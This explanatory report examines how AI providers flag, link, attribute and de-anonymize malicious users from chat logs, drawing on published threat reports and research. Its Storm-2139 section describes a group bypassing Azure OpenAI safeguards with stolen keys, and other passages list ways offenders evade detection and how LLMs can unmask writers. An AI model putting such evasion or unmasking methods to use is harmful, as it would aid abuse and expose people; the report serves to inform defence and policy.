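# How reliably AI providers can identify malicious users from their conversation histories

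## What it means to identify a malicious user

A *provider* is a company, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude, that runs an AI model on servers it controls and can see the traffic people send to it. An account's *conversation history* consists of the prompts and answers the provider stores for it, with their times. *Metadata* is the data about a conversation other than its text, such as the IP address (the number under which a connection appears on the internet), the device, the payment method and the hour of use.

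Some users are criminals or work for governments that run covert campaigns abroad, and they ask for phishing emails, malicious code or batches of fake comments. Providers search conversation histories for these users with automated classifiers and human investigators, and ban the accounts they find. "Identifying" a malicious user can mean any of four tasks: flagging an account as probably engaged in misuse, linking accounts that belong together, attributing activity to a particular group, or naming an individual. A provider can do one of these well and another hardly at all.

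### One phishing operator, four tasks

In an invented case, a man steals card numbers by sending fake delivery notices. He opens a chat account and asks for an email that appears to come from a parcel courier, saying that a package is stuck at customs and the recipient owes two euros, with a link. Over the next week he asks for the same email in six languages, and then for help copying the courier's payment page.

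*Flagging* his account means marking it as probably engaged in misuse, with no view on who he is. The text may be enough for that. It isn't conclusive, since a firm that trains its staff to spot phishing writes much the same emails, and the surrounding requests often have to tip the balance. (Nobody running a staff exercise needs a script that tests whether stolen cards still work.)

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and company investigators found the accounts in the chat product, the coding tool Claude Code and the API. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyze, so the sample can't show how many malicious users the company missed or how many innocent people it flagged. The paper also counts each account as one "actor",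 so a person who ran ten of the accounts would apparently count as ten actors. Correcting that would require linking the accounts to the same person.

Suppose the provider bans our operator and he returns with a new email address. *Account linking* is the judgment that two sessions or accounts belong to the same person or group. To link his accounts, the provider needs something that both have and that strangers rarely share, such as a payment card, a device identifier, the web address of the fake payment page, or an old template pasted in with the same typo. The topic of his prompts isn't enough, because many unrelated criminals write courier emails. A common IP address is weaker evidence because a whole university can share one, as can all the customers of a VPN, a service that routes people's traffic through its own machines and hides where they are.

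A provider can also link accounts across its products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam against Indonesian men, which the company nicknamed "Date Bait". OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and a business customer that used OpenAI's models in its own software. The scammers wrote their advertisements and many of their messages in ChatGPT, while an automated chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist.

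Suppose the provider now has six accounts and is confident that one operation runs them all. *Attribution* assigns the activity to a particular group, organization or state, and much of the evidence for it lies outside the six accounts. For example, someone may know that a certain gang registered the payment page's domain, or a bank may have seen the same scam before. The accounts may indicate little more than where the users are. In a case that OpenAI called "Silver Lining Playbook", users drafted emails to American officials and analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. They prompted in Simplified Chinese, which is standard in mainland China, while Hong Kong typically uses Traditional characters. They were mostly active during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs. OpenAI concluded that the accounts likely originated in China but named no organization behind them. It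 was able to link another set of accounts to Rybar, a Russia-origin network on Telegram and X, because text from those accounts appeared in posts under the Rybar brand.

Prosecutors need to know which person used an account. Finding the real name of someone who wrote without giving it is called *de-anonymization*. This is hard even when the provider has a name on file, because the user may have made up the name, paid with a stolen card, or bought the account from a stranger. To link the account to a person, the provider needs identifying details that the user revealed by accident (such as a CV pasted in for polishing), an identity document that someone has checked, or records held by a bank or phone company.

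Users sometimes reveal what they do without revealing who they are. For example, some users in the Date Bait network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". In the same publication, OpenAI links one account to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement and describes that person's status reports at length but does not give a name.

A provider need not do these tasks in this order. It could know every customer's legal name without knowing which of them is phishing. Which tasks it needs to do depends on its goal. It can close an account based on a flag alone, but it needs linking to keep the user from returning under a new account, and attribution to warn other companies about a particular gang.

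### What a provider can see

A provider can collect a lot of information about the user of an ordinary chat account. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026, version of 10 September) covers the name, contact details, date of birth and payment information on the account, the user's prompts, and any files, images, audio or video they upload. The company also logs the IP address, browser, device identifiers, operating system, time zone, and the date and time of each request. It estimates the user's general area from the IP address and receives information from outside security partners. Users who connect their device contacts also share their address books, but careful criminals presumably don't connect theirs.

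Some of these items are better evidence than others. Users can type any name or birth date into a sign-up form. The provider's machines record the IP address and the time, so the user can't simply invent them, but a VPN changes what the address reveals. A payment leaves a second record with a bank or card company. Only the text has to be at least partly truthful, because the operator can't get a courier email from the model without telling it that he wants one.

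Other consumer services collect a similar mix. Google can get a Gemini Apps user's general area from their device, their IP address, or the home and work addresses in their Google Account (Google, 2026). That account may be years older than the user's first prompt. Anthropic added verification data to its privacy policy in July 2026, but only for consumer accounts. Retention periods for all of this data vary.

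### When a business customer stands in between

Providers also sell access through an API, a programming interface that lets another company's software send prompts and receive answers. A writing assistant or customer-service bot can run on Claude or GPT without its users having accounts with Anthropic or OpenAI.

If our operator drafts his courier emails in such a writing app, the app's company has his login, card details and IP address. The AI provider may see only a request from the app's servers, made with the company's credentials and billed to its account. OpenAI's privacy policy does not cover content it processes for API customers, which falls under its agreements with those customers instead.

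The provider still receives the text. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for developers, the customer's software sends the earlier turns of a conversation along with each new one, so the provider can read the exchange as the software passes it on. But the provider has nothing linking one conversation to the next. Monday's email in Polish and Tuesday's payment page might come from one person or two, and they are mixed in with the requests of every honest user of the app.

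Providers therefore ask business customers to mark which requests come from the same end user. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a "safety identifier" to every request, a string that stays the same for each user. Customers are meant to create it by hashing the user's email address or internal ID. Hashing always turns the same text into the same scrambled string, and there is no practical way to reverse it. OpenAI can then tell that a user has returned without learning who the user is. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI accepts a session ID instead, which is little help in recognizing them once they start a new session.

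Customers have a reason to send user identifiers. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity can lead OpenAI to temporarily cut off a customer's entire organization if the customer doesn't send them. For customers that do, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. In what it considers high-confidence violations, OpenAI blocks the identifier outright, and it currently has no way to unblock one. But a user whose identifier is blocked can get a new one by registering with the app again under another email address, and OpenAI leaves it to the app company to stop him.

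Anthropic has two such labels. The older one is an optional user ID in the request, which Anthropic may use to help detect abuse and which must not contain a name, email address or phone number. The other is a 2026 beta feature called user profiles. Anthropic's *User Profiles* says that with this feature each request "can name who it's for". The customer registers an end customer once, receives a profile ID, and sends that ID with later requests. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* lists what a profile can hold, all of it optional, including a real-world name, the country, a hashed name and email address, and the date on which the person signed up with the app. Anthropic's *List User Profiles* states that these details are "not verified by Anthropic". A customer can also mark a profile as a company to which it resells Claude, in which case there may be two companies between Anthropic and the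 person using Claude. For some purposes Anthropic can deal with end customers more directly, through links that customers create to send them to a verification portal.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, recommends that customers pass on at least an end-user ID and the source IP address. This is more useful than a hash alone because an investigator can compare IP addresses across applications. All of Microsoft's fields are optional too, and a request with a misspelled field name still goes through, so an app could lose its users' identifiers without ever getting an error. Requests may also pass through another firm, such as Vercel, whose gateway between applications and models has its own field for a safety identifier.

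All of these labels work best when the customer is honest and diligent and only its user is malicious. They are less useful for linking a person across apps, since two apps will produce matching strings for the same person only if both hash the same email address in the same way. They are almost useless when the customer is the criminal, as with the business customer in Date Bait, who could have sent invented identifiers for invented users.

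### Measuring how often an identification is right

Suppose a provider has 1,000 accounts, 20 of which belong to phishing operators, and runs a detection system over all of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing operators | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Innocent users | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Suppose a system searches 1,000 users, 20 of whom are malicious, and flags 30, of whom 15 are malicious. *Precision* is the share of flagged users who are malicious, here 15 of 30, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of malicious users that the system flags, 15 of 20, or 75%. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent users that it flags, 15 of 980, or about 1.5%. The *base rate* is the share of all users searched who are malicious, 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

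The provider could truthfully advertise an error rate of 1.5% on innocent users, while a customer it banned by mistake could use the same table to show that half of the flags were wrong. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls as malicious users become rarer, even if the system does not change.

The same measures apply to the other tasks, but with different units. In account linking, the unit is a pair of accounts, and a false positive is a pair that the system links even though different people use the two accounts. In de-anonymization, the unit is a proposed name.

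A result also depends on whether the test guarantees a correct match. In a *closed-set test*, the right person is always among the candidates. For example, a researcher takes a new account belonging to the phishing operator and asks the system to match it to one of ten banned accounts, one of which is his. Blind guessing succeeds one time in ten. In an *open-set test*, the right person may be absent, so the system must be able to answer "none of these." A provider that checks new sign-ups against its banned accounts faces the open-set problem, because most new users have never had an account banned. A system that always had to pick its best candidate would wrongly accuse all of those users.

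Most matching systems produce a score for each pair of accounts, and someone then sets a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. Researchers often sum up the scores without committing to a threshold. The usual summary is the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", which equals the chance that a randomly chosen true pair scores above a randomly chosen false one:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{true}} > s_{\text{false}})$$

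AUC is the share of comparisons between a true pair and a false pair in which the true pair scores higher, with ties counting as half. If two true pairs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three false pairs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the true pair scores higher in five of the six comparisons, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing methods but a poor guide to how many of a provider's matches would be correct.

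The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the share of true pairs the system misses equals the share of false pairs it accepts. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. A lower equal error rate is better. The same measure applies to flagging single accounts. At an equal error rate of 5%, a system working on the thousand accounts above would miss one of the 20 operators and flag 49 of the 980 innocent users. A provider that bans people based on a flag would probably want a stricter threshold, which would miss more operators.

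## The main views on what conversation logs can reveal

Company investigators, de-anonymization researchers, skeptics about accuracy, advocates of identity checks and privacy advocates hold different views on how much a provider can learn from its logs. They disagree somewhat less than they appear to, because one may be thinking of identifying a propaganda network's accounts and another of finding a single person's name.

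### Company investigators

Investigators who read conversation logs for a living have the most confidence in them. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, specializes in covert influence operations, in which people hide their identities to sway public opinion. At a public event in June, he said his team can't judge a request by its text alone (OpenAI, 2026). An American who wants help with a tweet backing a candidate types much the same request as someone tied to Chinese law enforcement who will post the tweet from a fake American account. The harm lies in the deception, and Nimmo looks for it in the user's behavior: the language of the prompts, the time zone, the subjects the user keeps returning to, and whatever the user tells the model about themselves. Someone who prompts in Chinese during Beijing office hours and asks for posts in which Americans complain about their electricity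 bills is probably not a private citizen voicing their own complaint.

Investigators can also check their reading of a log against evidence outside it. If a user asks for a batch of tweets and those tweets appear on X within half a day, the log and the posts support each other. Nimmo argues that operators who used AI to fix their bad English overlooked that this exposed them to another team of investigators. Large operations are especially exposed, because one account that writes for hundreds of fake people produces a strong signal, and a single ban can silence them all.

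Nimmo's team has to consider the "alternative competing hypothesis" to avoid accusing the innocent, for example that a suspect is just commenting on his own country's politics. Colleagues challenge the evidence, and investigators drop some cases halfway through. Nimmo is also wary of blaming governments too quickly. In OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), a recorded conversation with the CNN journalist Jim Sciutto, he described a pro-Kremlin network that also advertised unlicensed gambling, which suggested that a PR firm with several clients was running it.

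Nimmo argues that when serious operators try to cover their tracks, hiding one signal tends to leave "a bigger fingerprint somewhere else". For example, some operators delete the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI writing but put nothing in their place, and the garbled sentences give them away. He told EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on disinformation, that human behavior changes far less than technology does. His argument is plausible, but all his examples come from operations that somebody caught, so they leave out any operator who hid successfully.

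The investigators acknowledge some limits. Users sometimes boast in their conversations, and OpenAI could not verify what romance scammers typed about their earnings. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), technical sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, because AI lets one person do what used to take a skilled team. When Anthropic's investigators link a hacking operation to a known Russian group, they call their attribution "consistent with public reporting", which is a weaker claim than saying their own logs prove it.

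### De-anonymization researchers

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have removed a protection they call "practical obscurity". Researchers have known for decades that a few facts, such as postcode, birth date and sex, can single out most people. People who wrote under false names stayed fairly safe anyway, because unmasking them took either structured data, such as tables of film ratings, or hours of a skilled investigator's time.

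A language model can pick out clues to an author's identity in ordinary text, such as an employer, a hobby or a habit of never capitalizing sentences. It can then search for people who fit and compare the most likely candidates. A good investigator would notice the same clues. But paying an investigator to spend a day on each of a million forum users would be too expensive, and a model makes something close to that affordable.

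The researchers consider outside attackers, such as stalkers, who work from what a person has written. A provider would start with more information because it also holds metadata, but its targets may reveal less about themselves. The researchers identified some scientists from transcripts in which they discussed their work with an AI interviewer. A scientist describing her research reveals a lot about who she is, while our phishing operator mostly talks about parcels and customs fees.

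Lermen and colleagues note that their test users were probably easier to identify than most, since many had publicly linked their accounts to their real names. They still expect a similar rate of wrong guesses on ordinary profiles, because a well-calibrated system would decline to answer when it had too little evidence. For ethical reasons, they did not try to identify truly anonymous forum users, so this expectation is untested for that group.

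The journalist Kelsey Piper makes a stronger claim about identifying people by their writing style. After Claude named her as the author of several unpublished drafts, she concluded that AI tools can probably unmask anyone who has published a lot under their own name and also writes anonymously, unless that person has been extremely careful for years. That would be a concern for bloggers and academics, but it is less clear whether the tools could identify a card thief who has never published anything.

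### Skeptics about accuracy

Glyn Moody calls the results of Piper's tests so far "anecdata" in Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI*. Stylometry, which identifies authors by measurable habits of writing, has disappointed people before. Moody cites the reporter John Carreyrou, who tried computerized stylometry in his search for Bitcoin's inventor but ended up studying the texts by hand.

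Some of the best skeptical arguments are in the comments under Moody's article. One reader noticed that the model's explanations of its guesses relied on subject matter, which wouldn't help identify people who write anonymously about things they would never discuss under their own names. Another asked how anyone could trust a match on text that may have gone through Grammarly or Google Translate. A third, who had read Techdirt for more than 15 years, gave Claude one of their own comments, and it suggested that the writer was the site's Mike Masnick or someone who reads him heavily. People partly pick up their style from each other, so a system could correctly identify a writer's community but name the wrong person.

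The skeptics' second argument is that malicious users are rare. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, raised the practical side of this in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She warned that many ways of clamping down on misuse are "likely to also incorrectly flag legitimate activity". Her main subject was distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's model, but she made the point about misuse in general. Companies have to trade off catching more misusers against keeping their products easy to use.

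Toner wants providers to keep looking for malicious users, and she recommends that they share threat intelligence. But rarity is an even bigger problem for a provider trying to recognize one banned operator among its new sign-ups. Lermen and colleagues accept that when a match is unlikely to exist at all, a guess is probably false.

Finally, serious offenders hide. They can use a VPN and a stolen card, and have another model rewrite their prompts. If the offenders who get caught are the careless ones, a provider could have an excellent record against scammers who openly identify themselves to ChatGPT and still miss the people it most wants to find. Moody doesn't expect unreliability to stop anyone from using the tools, because they are quick and cheap, and hundreds of millions of people already trust chatbots that sometimes produce nonsense.

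### Advocates of identity checks

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government extend such rules to the companies that rent out the computing power behind AI models. Others now want similar rules for the models' users.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view, focusing on AI tools that design proteins. Nobody can reliably tell from a designed protein whether it is dangerous, so the paper proposes that the provider also assess whether it trusts the user. A researcher would apply through a university or company, which would vouch for her and lose standing if she misused the tool. The provider would then compare her activity with her stated purpose. A vaccine developer who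 generated sequences resembling a flu virus could continue after a review, but someone who claimed to study mitochondria would face closer scrutiny for the same sequences.

Feldman and colleagues argue for combining identity checks with log monitoring, because identity checks alone would miss a verified user who gradually turns to misuse, and without them there would be no one to hold responsible. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, similarly treats control over access as a foundation for overseeing use.

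This reasoning is harder to apply to a chatbot. Feldman and colleagues contrast their specialized tools with popular LLMs, which a wide public uses for legitimate purposes. Most of those users have no biosafety committee to vouch for them. Providers nonetheless use the same reasoning for their riskier features. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from a defender or an attacker. Anthropic makes a broader claim in its announcement of ID checks, that responsibility "starts with knowing who is using it". Belshaw quotes the announcement with some distaste in *What you gonna do, Luke Skywalker?*.

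A provider that lacks such knowledge may have to block legitimate users too. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut foreign nationals off from two models, the company shut them down for everyone because it couldn't verify nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). But checks by one company may only move the problem elsewhere. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS, describes commercial services that resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts, which no single company can control. It calls for industry-wide standards and government penalties because, it argues, detection alone won't deter anyone. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that restricting access risks fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

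### Privacy advocates

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, bases its position on people's expectation that their chatbot conversations are private. It wants laws that limit how much personal data AI companies collect and keep. It also says companies should resist unlawful bulk surveillance requests and insist on a warrant before handing over data.

This argument applies however accurate the matching is. To find one phishing operator, a provider has to search the conversations of everyone who might be him, and most of those people have done nothing wrong. Better accuracy would protect them from wrongful bans but also make the system more useful to anyone who wanted to find a dissident or a whistleblower. On this view, storing the conversations is also a harm in itself. When a court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had tried to delete,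 EFF objected that the logs included people's daily habits, family holiday plans and fantasy games.

Providers also face pressure to report users to the police. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI decided not to give police a user's information because it saw no sign of imminent planning. The company said privacy and safety both matter, and that it puts safety first when a threat is credible and imminent. Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer, expected the case to start a debate over when companies must share what they see.

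### Where they agree

Nimmo, Toner, and Feldman and colleagues all accept that automated flags make mistakes or need checking. Nimmo's team has to present its evidence internally, and Feldman and colleagues want a person to review each case before a provider suspends anyone. Nimmo also confirms the researchers' point about cost from the provider's side, since he and his colleague Albert Zhang have AI agents search for suspicious networks while the two men do something else or sleep.

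Hardly anyone thinks one company's logs are enough to identify malicious users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious operators seldom stick to one platform and sometimes use several AI models. Feldman and colleagues propose that providers share lists of people they have excluded. A shared list would stop a banned user from switching to another provider, but it would also spread one company's mistakes to all the others.

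Some of the conflict is over what "attribution" means. Feldman and colleagues, who are biosecurity researchers, want attribution to an accountable person, and they write that monitoring can't enable it without verified identities. OpenAI's investigators attribute operations without verified identities, but they are often content to name a group or a country.

### What divides them

The remaining disagreements come down to eight questions, most of which evidence could at least narrow.

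1. How firm are the investigators' conclusions? Matching posts are good evidence that an account produced them, but they say less about who paid for the work. It would help if another company found the same network from its own data, or if a case reached court.
2. Do short prompts carry a stable personal style? The useful test would match prompts that the same people wrote on different days about unrelated subjects, so that the topic couldn't do the work.
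3. Can what people write lead to their names? Tests on chat logs from people who wanted to stay anonymous would be more telling than tests on forum users who had linked their own profiles. They are hard to run ethically, because checking the answer means unmasking someone.
4. Can a provider join activity that a user has spread over many sessions and accounts? Researchers could take accounts that they know share an operator, remove the common card or device, and see what they can still link.
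5. How often would a match be wrong? This depends on the false positive rate and on the base rate among the people searched. Successful appeals are some evidence, but many people who lose an account by mistake may never appeal.
6. How much can a careful adversary hide? Published takedowns can't answer this, since they leave out everyone who got away. Exercises in which testers know the detection methods and try to beat them would be better.
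7. Do identity checks work better than reading the logs? That depends on how cheaply a criminal can buy or borrow a verified account, and on how many honest users can't or won't show a document.
8. What may all this cost ordinary users? Researchers could count how many conversations employees read, or find out whether people stop asking chatbots about their health or politics. But someone who thinks it is wrong to search everyone's conversations won't change their mind because the error rate is low.

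## How company investigators trace accounts, and how firm their conclusions are

OpenAI and Anthropic periodically publish threat reports describing operations they have banned. In most cases, an investigator notices a suspicious account, looks for related accounts, compares what the users typed with what has appeared elsewhere on the internet, and then decides how firmly to say who was responsible.

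### From a first signal to a finding

The first signal usually comes from inside the company. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report through its own detection systems and investigations. The other two began with tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to an operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI warned Anthropic about a returning offender on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to someone using Claude to write fake grassroots tweets in Kenya. OpenAI also opened its "No Bell" case, about pro-Russian articles on African news sites, after a lead from Meta.

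An AI provider can catch an operation earlier than a social media company can, while the operators are still planning it and drafting posts. But the provider can't see where the text goes once the operators copy it out of the chat window. Its investigators then have to search X, Telegram or Facebook with the same access as the public, or ask the companies that run those sites.

When investigators find text from a conversation published online, it matters which came first. In a case that OpenAI called "Trolling Stone", several users defended an alleged Russian cult leader who had been arrested in Argentina. One of them edited an article with ChatGPT on 26 October, and it appeared online on 27 October. If the article had appeared online first, the user might have been an ordinary reader who pasted it into ChatGPT.

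Investigators can also use evidence from outside the company's own data to judge how large an operation is. Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites shared one hosting setup, and on 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

### Seven tweets from one prompt

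OpenAI's Rybar case is one of the best documented. Rybar's main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users OpenAI banned mostly prompted in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English and Spanish, some of which then appeared on Rybar's channels and website.

The main user also asked for batches of short English comments. OpenAI searched for these and found exact copies posted by X and Telegram accounts that had no declared connection to Rybar. Once, the user got seven tweets from a single prompt, and six X accounts each posted a different one. Their view counts ranged from 57 to over 150,000. Six unconnected people would not independently write tweets that match one batch in a user's ChatGPT history. For our phishing operator, the equivalent would be finding his courier email, word for word, in a victim's inbox.

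OpenAI also had the user's other requests as evidence that he or she worked for Rybar, which the matches alone don't show. The user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including running X and Telegram accounts, and to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. The user also promoted REST Media, a news outlet that outside researchers had already linked to Rybar. In August the user pasted in a REST article about German influence in Moldova and asked for comments on it. Three Telegram channels posted three of those comments, each with a link to the article.

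OpenAI could not confirm how the comments got from ChatGPT to the accounts that posted them. Those accounts sometimes posted material that OpenAI's models had not written, so the user may have run them all or may have been one of several suppliers. OpenAI also found no activity in Africa that matched the sales pitches. The ChatGPT accounts were almost certainly used to write material for Rybar, but it is much less clear whether the main user was an employee, a contractor or a partner hoping for a share of the business.

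### When there is no text to match

The user of the account that OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement mostly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports about harassing dissidents and critics. The posts that OpenAI later found online did not appear to come from its models, so the investigators could not search for copies of ChatGPT's answers and instead looked for what the status reports described.

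In mid-October 2025 the user asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report mentioned a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found the hashtag in posts from late October onwards on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. Many of the accounts posting it were only days old.

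Another prompt described a website that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents and called itself a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". OpenAI recognized the phrase from the logo of a site it had exposed in 2024 as part of Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda network. Meta had earlier attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

This kind of match is weaker evidence than identical text, because a user could describe an operation after merely reading about it. For example, the status reports claimed credit for a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, but Voice of America had covered the false reports of his death in 2023. The hashtag is better evidence because the campaign drew so little attention that an outsider was unlikely to have known about it. On one YouTube channel that used the hashtag, no video had more than four views a month later. OpenAI said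 only that an X account that had posted an obituary closely resembled the user's claims, and that it could not directly attribute the account to any specific operation.

### A Russian espionage operator

Hackers don't usually publicize their work, so investigators have to compare their targets and methods with those of known groups. Anthropic did this with GTG-20006, its label for an espionage operation whose members included a Russian speaker using the handle "JackPoterz".

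Anthropic saw the operation scan the email and remote access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organizations. The operators copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days reverse-engineering the software of a drone's vision system. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, to infect the devices of guests with ties to Ukraine. Microsoft had described the hotel technique in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch.

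Anthropic concluded that its attribution was consistent with public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. If earlier investigators named the wrong group, Anthropic's logs could match their findings and the attribution would still be wrong. The targets are strong evidence that the operators were serving Russian state interests, but weaker evidence for one particular group, since more than one Russian agency is presumably interested in Ukrainian drones.

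Readers can't judge how close the fit is. Anthropic does not describe how it first noticed the operation or how many accounts the operators used. News coverage did not add an independent check. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the operator's actions as "matching behaviors linked to Midnight Blizzard", which is a little firmer than Anthropic's wording.

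### How to read the confidence labels

OpenAI mostly expresses its confidence in words such as "likely" and "very likely". Anthropic sometimes grades a conclusion as low, medium or high confidence.

| What Anthropic concluded | Stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Two clusters of accounts that monitored Chinese dissidents belonged to the same actor | High |
| That actor was a contractor for government clients, not a state body | Medium |
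| An operator recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security, not part of it | Low |
| An operator running a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood had links to officials of the United Arab Emirates | High |

In the case behind the first two conclusions, Anthropic was surer that the accounts belonged together than of who employed the person behind them. That makes sense, because a provider can see in its own records that two clusters of accounts share infrastructure, but evidence of who employs someone is usually outside those records.

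Investigators can often identify a contractor but not confirm who hired it. Anthropic named LKM Company but could not confirm who had paid for its articles. The network published 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of them favorable to the government there, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work. In its "High Five" case, OpenAI connected a large number of comments praising the Philippine president to the marketing company Comm&Sense Inc., but referred to the firm's client only as "presumed".

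The high-confidence conclusions tend to involve users who revealed who they were. In the Emirati case, the operator kept a file of standing instructions for Claude that named senior officials as the intended readers of the work. Users at three Iranian propaganda bodies tried to hide by using VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Their documents carried official footers, and Anthropic found public sources that corroborated some of the users' roles. Without such support, a user's claim is much weaker evidence. In a case called "Sneer Review", someone told ChatGPT that they worked for China's Propaganda Department. OpenAI reported the claim but said it had no independent evidence to verify it.

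These labels come from intelligence work, where "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence, not a fixed probability. Anthropic attaches no percentages to the labels in these cases. Counting how many high-confidence conclusions later turned out to be right would test the labels, but there is seldom an independent way to learn the truth.

### Cases where investigators held back

In its June 2025 report, OpenAI described users applying for remote technology jobs under what appeared to be false identities. They used ChatGPT to produce résumés in bulk and answer interview questions in real time. They also asked how to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country. OpenAI called the behavior consistent with a well-known scheme in which North Koreans take foreign IT jobs, but it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities.

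This is partly because even a user whose location OpenAI had established beyond doubt might have been only a hired helper. OpenAI distinguished between the scheme's core operators and people who were probably contractors, some of them apparently in Africa. The core operators also tried to recruit people in the United States to receive company laptops, which others would then control from abroad.

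OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a case in which investigators accepted one connection but not another. In the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, users prompted in Simplified Chinese for cartoons and comments criticizing American trade policy. An X account that posted one of the cartoons had also shared images attacking the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos. Accounts from an older Chinese operation, "Nine-emdash Line", had previously shared the same images. OpenAI did not consider this enough to establish that the two operations were connected. Anyone can copy an image from X, including a sympathizer who doesn't know the people who made it.

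OpenAI judged that the campaign was "likely" part of the same network as some X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they repeatedly reposted and interacted with the campaign's accounts. Once, accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. Any one of these facts could be a coincidence, but it would be odd if they all were.

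OpenAI also could not establish which institution the users belonged to, although their vocabulary was typical of people associated with China's public security system. One of them described the social media accounts they ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for groups that flood a site with comments.

Anthropic says it generally bans the accounts and attributes the activity to the organization behind it, but it has left some attributions unresolved. It does not know who wrote the fake tweets in Kenya. Their tone made a link to the ruling coalition plausible, but the same person used the same method to advertise shops. In another case, a user in China drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Anthropic believed the user was associated with a Chinese defense manufacturer but could not determine which one.

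### Storm-2139 and the question of names

In these cases the companies published the names of firms and institutions, and occasionally a hacker's handle, but not the legal name of the person typing. Microsoft went further in a lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. Members of the group collected access keys that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed online and used them to get into the Azure OpenAI Service. They altered the service to bypass its safeguards and resold access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities.

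Microsoft discovered the abuse in July 2024, according to the security news site teiss. In December it sued ten people in a federal court in Virginia. CyberScoop reported that the company said at the time that it did not know their names or where they lived, and that it identified them only by their websites and tools.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after the court papers became public in January, members began to speculate online about who the defendants were. One anonymous poster wrote that a developer known as "Fiz" had leaked his first name on two coding sites, and another post linked to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. The writer of one email about a man called "Drago" remarked that all his information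 was public.

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four people: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran ("Fiz"), Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom ("Drago"), Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. These are allegations in a civil case, not findings by the court.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) states that the company identified Yadegarnia and two others, whom it did not name, through "investigation and discovery". Discovery is the legal process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains records and testimony from the other side and from outsiders such as hosting companies. The complaint does not specify which records led to which person, and it gives no source for the other three named defendants' names when it introduces them. Some of the names may have come from discovery and others from the members' carelessness, but Microsoft does not say that anyone's prompts helped identify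 them.

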